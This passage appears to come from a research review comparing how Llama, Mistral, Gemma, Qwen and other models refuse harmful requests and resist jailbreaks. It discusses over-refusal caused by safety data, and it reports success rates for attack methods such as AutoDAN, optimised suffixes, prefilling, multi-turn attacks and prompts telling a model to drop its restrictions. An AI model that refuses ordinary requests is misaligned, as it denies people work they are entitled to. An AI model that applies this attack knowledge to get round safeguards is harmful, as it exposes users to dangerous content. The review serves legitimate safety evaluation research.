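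In Qwen and Gemma, removing the chat version's refusal direction from the base model almost eliminated its refusals. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. But removing the direction had little effect on the first Llama, which refused about half of the harmful requests, though more bluntly than its chat version.

The refusals may come from ChatGPT's answers, which have spread across the web and may have entered the pretraining text of newer models. This could give models from different companies a common way of refusing. It can't explain the first Llama's refusals, because that model's web text dates from before ChatGPT's release. Filtering is another possible source, since Google removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data. With only three models, Kissane and colleagues could not separate these explanations from differences in ability.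 They also counted refusals by their opening phrases, which probably missed some.

Base models from the Llama and Mistral families refuse harmful requests at different rates. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates of 48% for Llama 3 8B, 35% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 16% for Mistral 7B on another collection of harmful requests.

These rates depend heavily on how the researcher formats the request, because a base model has no fixed format for conversation. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that an Olmo base model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one short opening and 0.2% with another. The openings used the same word and differed only in the punctuation and line breaks before it. Differences between base models are therefore meaningful only if the researcher tries several formats.

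Yu and colleagues also searched each base model for a small set of internal units that could produce refusals on its own. Removing this set, which made up less than 1% of the model, raised the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 33–48% to about 90%. But when they repeated the search on a single checkpoint of Llama 3 8B, the sets they found overlapped by only 26%. Finding such a set in Llama, Mistral and Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the three refuse in the same way.

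Experiments show that changing the pretraining text can affect a model's safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding reflections on safety to pretraining lowered a base model's attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92% with one version and 1.01% with another. If two companies add similar material, their models could give similar refusals before any safety training.

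### The same safety data on different base models

Researchers can separate the effects of safety data from those of the base model by tuning several base models on identical examples. *Refuse without Refusal*, the controlled study from September 2026, does this with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It tunes each model with the same settings on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In the standard version of the data, the answer to a harmful request opens with a refusal and then gives the reason.

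The table compares these models with the chat versions the companies released. It shows the percentages of harmful AdvBench requests and harmless XSTest requests each model answered.

| Model | Harmful, same data | Harmful, company's version | Harmless, same data | Harmless, company's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 7 | 39 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1 | 69 | 49 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 3 | 44 | 76 |
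| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 13 | 37 | 93 |

The companies' own versions differ by up to 66 points on harmful requests, but the models tuned on the same data differ by only one point. On a second set of harmful requests, Mistral's own chat version answered 78%, while the retrained version answered none. Mistral's base model therefore can't be the main reason its chat version complies so often, since 256 safety examples were enough to make the base model refuse.

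Part of this similarity comes from overcaution, because the retrained models also refused more than half of the harmless requests. However, they stayed alike on harmful requests when the training answers gave only the reasons, without a refusal sentence. They still answered no more than 4% of the harmful AdvBench requests, although the share of harmless requests they answered rose to between 65% and 75%. Changing the form of the training answers changed each model's share of harmless requests answered by 24 to 32 percentage points, while models trained on the same form of data differed by at most 12.

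The models also remained close on harder test suites. After training on the standard data, Llama complied with 27% of requests on SORRY-Bench, Mistral with 20% and Gemma with 19%. In Xie and colleagues' comparison of earlier chat models on the same benchmark, Mistral had complied about three times as often as the other two.

Another experiment in the study shows how a quirk in the data can produce the same mistake in different models. The researchers added a refusal sentence only to training answers for harmful requests that contained a chosen word, such as "steal". Afterwards, all four models answered fewer harmless requests containing "steal", with drops of 12 percentage points for Llama, 28 for Mistral and 26 for both Gemma and Qwen. The effect extended somewhat beyond the chosen word, as most versions also gave fewer answers about money. The four models' shared fault is over-refusal rather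 than a vulnerability to jailbreaks, but it has a known cause in the safety data.

The study reports refusal rates but not which prompts each model refused, so the models might comply with different harmful prompts. It also used small safety datasets and a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, and a company's full training may interact with the base model differently.

### Differences between pretraining runs

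In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models prompt by prompt, each with one billion parameters and a Llama-style architecture. They started with 75 base models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 text collections, and gave two copies of each the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how strongly the models' non-refusal rates correlated across prompts, after correcting for sampling noise.

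| What two models share, besides safety data, method and architecture | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining text, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither text nor run | 0.779 |

The particular pretraining run mattered much more than the text. Models from different runs on the same text were only slightly more alike than models trained on different text. Random starting values and data order don't fully explain the difference between runs. When Chang and colleagues repeated a run with both unchanged, the correlation averaged 0.844, still closer to the figure for separate runs than to the figure for models built from one run. Small hardware and software differences during training were apparently enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

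Models that share neither text nor run still have a high correlation of 0.779. Their common safety data, method and architecture may contribute, but part of the correlation comes from prompt difficulty, since some jailbreaks work on nearly every model. On one set of prompts, Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of the request and of the jailbreak template (the fixed wording around the request). The gap between models from one run and models from separate runs on the same text then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the likeness between separate runs therefore came from the strength of the templates and how hard the requests were to refuse.

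Pretraining text affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in average failure rates (uncertainty range 12% to 70%), compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training. The effect of text can also appear late. In an experiment from *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that differed only in the last part of their pretraining text refused similarly after supervised fine-tuning, but differently after further identical training.

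Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety data for three of the base models with other public examples. Models from the same run still correlated more strongly than models from separate runs, by 0.178 compared with 0.175 for the original data. The influence of the individual run therefore doesn't depend on one set of safety examples. Both differences come from comparing models that share the same safety data, so they don't show how much that data affects which jailbreaks work. All the results come from small models with one architecture, and the test with other safety data used only one collection of pretraining text.

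### Why three released models can't separate the causes

The developers' reports outline how they trained the models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, describes repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, with safety examples that include borderline requests. Google's *Gemma 2* report (2024) describes using a reward model for preference training and pretraining the smaller Gemma 2 models by distillation from a larger one. Meta also used distillation for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. *Mistral 7B* (2023) presents the model's first chat version as a simple demonstration, fine-tuned on public instruction data. None of the three companies has published its full set of safety examples.

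The three families therefore differ in pretraining text, safety data, method, date and architectural details. Three models give only two independent differences, too few to estimate the effects of so many causes. For example, Mistral's high compliance could come from having few safety examples or no later preference-training stage. The retraining experiment makes the base model an unlikely explanation, but its results are consistent with either of the other two.

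Adding more models from the same families gives only limited help in separating these causes. Refusal behaviour may be more stable within a family than between families, but models in a family usually share data, methods and design. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models' errors in question answering were more correlated when the models shared a developer or an architecture, but those effects are also hard to attribute to one cause. Distillation adds to the difficulty because it can link models from different companies. Angell and colleagues found that training one model on harmless answers from another company's model made jailbreaks transfer better between the two.

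### An experiment that could separate them

A controlled experiment would change one cause at a time. Researchers could take the base versions of one Llama, one Mistral and one Gemma model, and tune separate copies of each on two sets of safety data. They would use supervised fine-tuning alone for some copies and add preference training for others, then repeat every run with the examples in a different order, producing 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 models. Each model would answer the same plain requests and jailbreaks several times, and the researchers would compare the refusal profiles after adjusting for prompt difficulty.

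| What two models share | What unusually high agreement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Safety data and method, but not the base model | The likeness comes from safety training |
| Base model and method, but not the safety data | The likeness comes from pretraining or architecture |
| Base model and safety data, but not the method | The likeness does not depend on the choice of method |

One safety dataset could also deliberately leave out requests in a certain language, and the other could leave out requests for a certain kind of harm. If mismatched generalisation were the cause, all three base models would fail on the requests missing from whichever dataset they were trained on. If each base model failed in the same places with either dataset, the failures would have to have another cause.

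Fine-tuning the released base models can't separate the effects of pretraining text and architecture, because the models differ in both. Researchers would have to pretrain at least two designs on the same text, with several runs of each, and then give all of them the same safety training. Without repeated runs, they could mistake the chance differences that Chang and colleagues found for an effect of architecture. The 24 tuned models would be much cheaper to produce. *Refuse without Refusal* already includes four base models tuned on identical data, and comparing their answers prompt by prompt would be a useful first step.

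## What can small models show, and what can they not?

The experiments that best separate these causes use small models, because few researchers can afford to train a large one repeatedly. Whether the results hold for larger models depends partly on why a small model resists an attack. The model may detect the harm and refuse, or it may be unable to follow the attacker's instructions.

### Fifty-nine small models

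In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (November 2026), Wang, He and colleagues tested 59 instruction-tuned models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They put 70 harmful questions to each model, both as plain requests and with 11 attacks. Five attacks added a string optimised against the model. Two adapted a written template using the model's next-token probabilities. The other four were templates collected from users, persuasion, repeated rewriting of the request by a second model, and a conversation over several turns. They also ran the same tests on two larger models, Qwen3 14B and StableLM 2 12B.

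The average attack success rate (ASR) over the 12 tests exceeded 40% in 36 of the 59 small models (61.0%). In 22 of the 59 (37.3%), more than half of the plain requests succeeded. These shares depend on which models were in the sample, and six of the 22 are versions of one model, TinyLlama 1.1B. All seven Llama and Gemma models averaged below 40%, and the sample has no Mistral model.

Size had almost no relation to the average ASR. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation (ρ) of +0.11, on a scale from −1 (larger models always have lower ASRs) to 1 (larger models always have higher ones), with 0 meaning no trend. But the average combines opposite trends, as the table shows. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

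| Test | ρ with number of parameters | ρ with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.21 | −0.71 |
| An optimised string (PEZ) | −0.17 | −0.60 |
| Templates evolved by a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | +0.44 | +0.36 |
| Template with a searched suffix | +0.50 | +0.55 |
| Conversation over several turns | +0.41 | +0.54 |
| Average of all 12 | +0.11 | −0.33 |

More capable models refused plain requests more often, but attacks that require a model to follow a long template or a conversation also succeeded on them more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ability to follow such inputs makes models vulnerable to these attacks. A comparison of two versions of Phi-3 Mini, which differ mainly in how much text they can take in, supports this. AutoDAN succeeded on 33% of questions with the long-context version and 17% with the other. The template with a searched suffix succeeded on 87%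 with both.

Models in the same family share data and methods, so these correlations are less certain than they would be with 59 independent models.

### What changing the training does

Small models are more informative when researchers compare versions of one model, because the versions have similar abilities. Wang and colleagues compared models that had been released in two versions, one with supervised fine-tuning alone and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO) added. Adding DPO usually made the models easier to attack. For MiniCPM 2B, it raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 19% to 46% and the average attack success rate from 42% to 61%. For two generations of H2O-Danube 1.8B, the average attack success rate rose by 9 and 7 points.

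The models with the extra stage often began with a refusal and then complied. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few harmful requests. The method alone can't be the cause, because Meta also used it for the Llama 3.2 models, which did better than most.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained three of the weaker models to refuse prompts made with one attack, the template with a searched suffix. The average ASR fell from 58% to 10%, and that attack stopped working. Prompts rewritten by an attacking model still succeeded 21% of the time, and attacks spread over several turns worked about as well as before. The three models came from two developers, yet on average the training left them vulnerable to the same attacks. This fits the earlier evidence that safety data can give unrelated models the same weakness.

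### Equal averages, different weaknesses

Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B have almost the same average attack success rate (ASR) in Wang and colleagues' results, but their rates for individual attacks differ greatly. The table gives the rates in percent.

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 27 | 11 | 23 |
| Templates collected from users | 17 | 38 | 41 |
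| Request rewritten by an attacking model | 73 | 54 | 46 |
| Evolved templates (AutoDAN) | 10 | 86 | 87 |
| Template with a searched suffix | 89 | 83 | 93 |
| An optimised string (PEZ) | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Conversation over several turns | 49 | 43 | 44 |
| Average of all 12 | 39.3 | 38.4 | 38.8 |

AutoDAN succeeded on 7 of the 70 questions with the Llama model and on 60 and 61 with the two Gemma models. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. Without AutoDAN, the average success rates would be 42% for Llama and 34% for both Gemma models, so the near-equality of the overall averages depends on which attacks the researchers included.

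Llama 3.2 3B may have resisted AutoDAN because it had learned to refuse templates of that kind, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. The templates probably weren't too complex for the model, since another elaborate template succeeded 89% of the time.

The two Gemma models look alike here, but the whole family does not. AutoDAN succeeded only 7% of the time against the first Gemma 2B, while the optimised string succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 15% against Gemma 2 2B. The first model's average was 32%, only six points from Gemma 2 2B's, even though the attacks' relative success reversed between generations.

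*LJ-Bench*, the benchmark of questions about crimes, has a similar example that includes Mistral. A judge scored each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (full help). Under a prompt that dictated how the reply should begin, Llama 3.1 8B and the first Gemma 2B both averaged 1.5, while Mistral 7B averaged 4.1. Under a prompt that told the model to set aside its restrictions, Llama averaged 4.2, Mistral 4.6 and Gemma 1.3. Llama therefore scored close to Gemma under the first attack and close to Mistral under the second.

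### When a model does not understand the attack

A model that loses track of a complicated prompt may write something irrelevant. A judge looking for harmful help will count that answer as safe. If u is the share of attacks that a model understands, and v is the share of those with which it complies, then

ASR = u · v.

Suppose a small model understands 20% of the attacks and complies with 90% of those, while a larger one understands 95% and complies with 50% of those. The small model's attack success rate (ASR) is 18% and the larger model's is about 48%, although the larger one refuses a much larger share of the attacks it understands.

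MobiLlama 0.5B, from the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, complied with 53% of the plain harmful requests in Wang and colleagues' tests. The AutoDAN attack never succeeded against it, and conversations over several turns succeeded on one question in 70. A model that complies with that many plain requests has little safety training to protect it, so these attacks most likely failed because the model could not follow the attack prompts.

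Wang and colleagues checked this by having another model rate each answer's relevance to the attacker's goal from 1 to 3. The families that best resisted complex attacks gave the least relevant answers, and their relevance fell most from plain requests to attacks. A refusal might also score low, so the ratings alone don't prove that the attacks confused the models. They are convincing evidence of confusion for families such as MobiLlama because those models seldom refuse the plain requests.

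The 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 had the lowest average attack success rate of the 59 models, at 20%. The two adapted templates never worked on it, while both succeeded on about nine in ten questions with the 1-billion-parameter version. Confusion could explain the difference, but refusals may also have contributed, since the smaller model declined or failed to answer 87% of the plain requests.

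A defence can produce the same effect. Wang and colleagues tested one that splits the words of a prompt into unusual tokens. It brought the average ASR close to 20% for most attacks, but in one case the model misread "identity theft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. Misreadings like this will also affect ordinary users.

Confused answers make a small model look vulnerable if the judge counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure, and safe if the judge counts only harmful help. Chang and colleagues used the first rule in the comparison of identically trained models. Models with 150 million parameters failed on 78% of jailbreak prompts, those with 300 million on 70%, and those with 1 billion on 49%. Very small models also refuse too rarely to be good subjects for comparing refusal profiles.

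Answers that count as harmful may still be of little use, because some of the weaker model families repeated themselves heavily. When attacks on Dolly succeeded, its answers had a repetition rate of 0.8, compared with less than 0.05 for the two larger models. A small model's attack success rate can therefore overstate the danger of its answers. It can also understate how readily the model would comply if it were better at interpreting prompts.

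### Qwen3 32B in Yoruba

Confusion also occurs in larger models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws heavily on English. Native speakers judged a sample of about 120 answers for each model in each language, and separately recorded whether the model had understood the request. The table shows the percentages for four of the models.

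| Model | Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | English | 34 | 13 | 99 |
| | Yoruba | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| | Pidgin | 27 | 28 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 21 | 34 | 82 |
| | Yoruba | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| | Pidgin | 8 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 38 | 16 | 74 |
| | Yoruba | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| | Pidgin | 36 | 31 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 69 | 13 | 98 |
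| | Yoruba | 55 | 6 | 92 |
| | Pidgin | 67 | 12 | 98 |

Qwen3 32B's ASR in Yoruba is the lowest in the table, but it understood only about 10 of the 120 requests and refused almost none, so the result shows very little about what it would do if it understood Yoruba. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, it gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had a low ASR in Yoruba, but it understood 92% of the requests and refused more than half.

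In English, the 70B Llama model gave harmful answers about half as often as the 8B model, but in Yoruba it gave them almost three times as often, because it handled the language better and still refused none of the prompts. A researcher who tested only the 8B model in Yoruba would have underestimated the risk from the 70B model.

The comprehension scores are imperfect. Annotators judged that GPT-4o Mini understood 50% of the English requests and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. The model refused 47% of the English requests and almost none of the Yoruba ones, so its refusals may have confused the annotators. This problem doesn't affect the result for Qwen, which they credited with understanding 99% of the English requests even though it refused a third of them. Anyanwu and colleagues recommend reporting comprehension alongside refusals and harmful answers.

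### A small model that did refuse

*LJ-Bench* provides evidence that a small model can be safe because it refuses harmful requests, rather than because it is unable to answer them. The first Gemma 2B was the smallest of the 16 models tested and one of the two most resistant open-weight models. It refused 92.4% of plain requests and at least 62.9% under each of five jailbreaks. When a jailbreak worked, it gave specific answers.

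The refusal rates don't fully rule out confusion, because the benchmark counted any answer with the lowest harm score as a refusal, and an irrelevant answer could get that score too. The paper also prints only one example of a detailed harmful answer. In a further test, an attacking model kept rewriting the request, and Gemma 2B's average score rose to about 4.5 out of 5. This is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model was clearly able to give harmful help. Such an attack can keep simplifying its wording until the target understands, so it helps check whether a small model's resistance comes from refusal rather than confusion.

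Gemma does seem to resist fixed prompts, but it doesn't resist a persistent attacker. Llama 3.1 8B also scored about 4.5 under the same attack, though it behaved quite differently from Gemma on some of the fixed prompts.

### From small models to large ones

The two larger models that Wang and colleagues tested give little support for a general rule about size. StableLM 2 12B complied with 19% of plain requests, compared with 61% and 76% for two 1.6-billion-parameter versions. But Qwen3 14B complied with 20%, close to the 23% for Qwen3 4B, and both averaged 41% over all tests.

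*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) covered a much wider range, with twelve models from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They included Mixtral 8x7B, an older Mistral model with 47 billion parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests and the same requests inside published jailbreaks. The table gives some of the results in percent, including the share of jailbreak replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

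| Model | ASR, plain | ASR, jailbreak | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.8 | 65.2 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 17.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 41.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 1.4 |

The large models were much safer than the small ones and gave far fewer muddled replies. The judge sometimes counted a muddled reply as a successful attack, which inflates the small models' attack success rates. But even if every muddled reply had been wrongly counted as a success, most of the small models would still have had rates of around 40%, compared with an average of 16% for the large ones.

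Pal also found that jailbreaks multiplied the odds of compliance by a fairly similar factor in all twelve models, from about 6 to 18. If that held generally, a small model could help predict how a large one responds to an attack. For Llama 3.2 3B, the odds rose by a factor of 9.8. Applying this factor to Llama 3.1 70B's 3.4% compliance rate without jailbreaks gives a predicted ASR of 26% with them, somewhat above the 17% that Pal measured. Using the small model's 54% ASR under jailbreaks as the prediction would have been much less accurate.

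Such predictions would be unreliable for many attacks. Llama 3.2 3B was less likely to comply with AutoDAN prompts than with plain requests, so no constant factor fits every kind of jailbreak. Large models also comply with plain requests so rarely that a few errors by the judge could change the factor considerably.

Part of the apparent effect of size may come from how Pal ran the models. Pal ran the small ones locally at 4-bit precision and the large ones on hosted services with different decoding settings, and did not run any model both ways. Results for the same model also vary between studies. Jailbreaks collected largely from users succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B 54% of the time in Pal's test, but Wang and colleagues' user templates succeeded against it only 17% of the time.

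Other evidence suggests that the trend with model size is not steady. *JailBound* (2026) reports that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was easier to jailbreak than smaller and larger models in its series, and that mid-sized models were also the easiest to jailbreak in two Qwen series. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that such reversals make it risky to extrapolate from small models. Jailbreak transfer may also change with size, since Angell and colleagues found that it was more closely linked to model similarity among their larger models.

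### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This could give a model time to detect that a request is harmful. It could also weaken the conclusion that refusals depend mostly on the first few words of a reply, because the answer now comes after a long stretch of reasoning.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think, Phi-4 Reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B. A simple classifier could use a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether it would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The first word itself was a poor predictor, so the information was in the model's internal state.

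They then cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and generated eight answers from each fragment. These answers were nearly always consistent in whether they refused. They also compared each prompt's usual outcome with and without reasoning, and found it was the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Where the outcome differed, reasoning made three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS refuse more of both. These results suggest that the early commitment found in ordinary chat models persists in reasoning models of moderate size. None of the four models comes from the Llama, Mistral or Gemma families.

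Comparisons between models are less consistent. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. The paper attributes their safety to their reasoning, but they also differ from the other models in developer and training data. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that reasoning models, especially Phi-4, generally did poorly on safety. In the first study, supplying the start of a model's response, an attack already known to work on ordinary chat models, more than tripled the average attack success rate. For Seed-OSS 36B, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

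The data used to teach reasoning appears to matter more than reasoning itself. Wang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and its average attack success rate was 29%. Two other models of the same size, whose training included reasoning about safety, averaged 7% and 2%.

Reasoning can also raise the ASR by making a model more competent. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that act in the physical world, and no model refused any harmful task at any reasoning setting. The ASR of OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra still rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort, because the model failed to complete more of the tasks at low effort. A lower ASR may therefore only mean less ability, even for a leading model.

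### Hosted services and their filters

On a hosted service, the ASR also depends on any separate filters. If a filter stops a share f of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, then

ASR of the service = u · v · (1 − f).

The value of f can vary greatly between attacks. Wang and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that detects harmful text, in front of their 59 models. It roughly halved the ASR of most attacks but reduced the ASR of the template with a searched suffix by only 2%. A second filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, had nearly the opposite strengths. It stopped many optimised strings and adapted templates but did almost nothing against fluent requests written by an attacking model.

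A filter can therefore change which of two models looks weaker. Gemma 2 2B differs from Llama 3.2 3B mainly in its vulnerability to AutoDAN, an attack that the second filter often blocks. With that filter in place, fluent rewritten requests would matter more, and those worked better on the Llama model.

*LJ-Bench* tested a hosted filter directly, although on an old model, by running Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at two settings of the service's content filter. Under the prompt that dictated the opening of the reply, the average harm score was 3.5 with the weaker setting and 2.2 with the stricter one. Under two attacks that kept refining the request, the stricter setting lowered the score by only 0.1, to 3.8 and 4.7. The filter mainly helped against fixed prompts, so tests that use only fixed prompts may overstate the difference between hosted and open models for an attacker who can adapt.

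A hosted model can also be hard to hold constant. Pal accessed most of the large open-weight models through a gateway that chooses among providers by price, availability and speed, so two runs of the same model may use different software.

### Controls for ability

The most direct control is to put harmless requests into the same form as the attack. For example, a researcher could take a jailbreak template, replace the harmful question with one about cooking, and check whether the model answers it. The researcher could also use this control to compare two models that have the same attack success rate (ASR) under the template.

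| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests in the template | 20% | 20% |
| Followed harmless requests in the template | 25% | 95% |
| Estimated compliance with the attacks it understood | 80% | 21% |

The last row estimates v by dividing the first row by the second. Model A refuses almost none of the requests it understands, while Model B refuses most of them. The estimate assumes that the harmful and harmless questions are equally hard to understand. A model may also refuse the harmless version because it has learned to treat the template itself as suspect, as Claude did with one role-play format. The judge should therefore record refusals separately from confused answers, and the second row should count a refused request as understood if the refusal shows that the model followed it.

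Researchers comparing families should match the models by ability as well as size. Two models with 3 billion parameters can differ a great deal in how well they follow instructions, which standard tests measure. If a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model scored similarly on such a test, a gap between their attack success rates would be harder to attribute to confusion about the prompts. Testing several sizes from each family would then show whether the gap persists in more capable models.

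*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) already includes the plain-request baseline recommended earlier. It sends every harmful request to each system both directly and under attack, with the same settings. The systems vary in family, size and safety configuration. A researcher could run one open-weight model both locally and through a hosted service, with the same prompts and decoding settings. Any difference in refusals would then come from the service, not the model's size.
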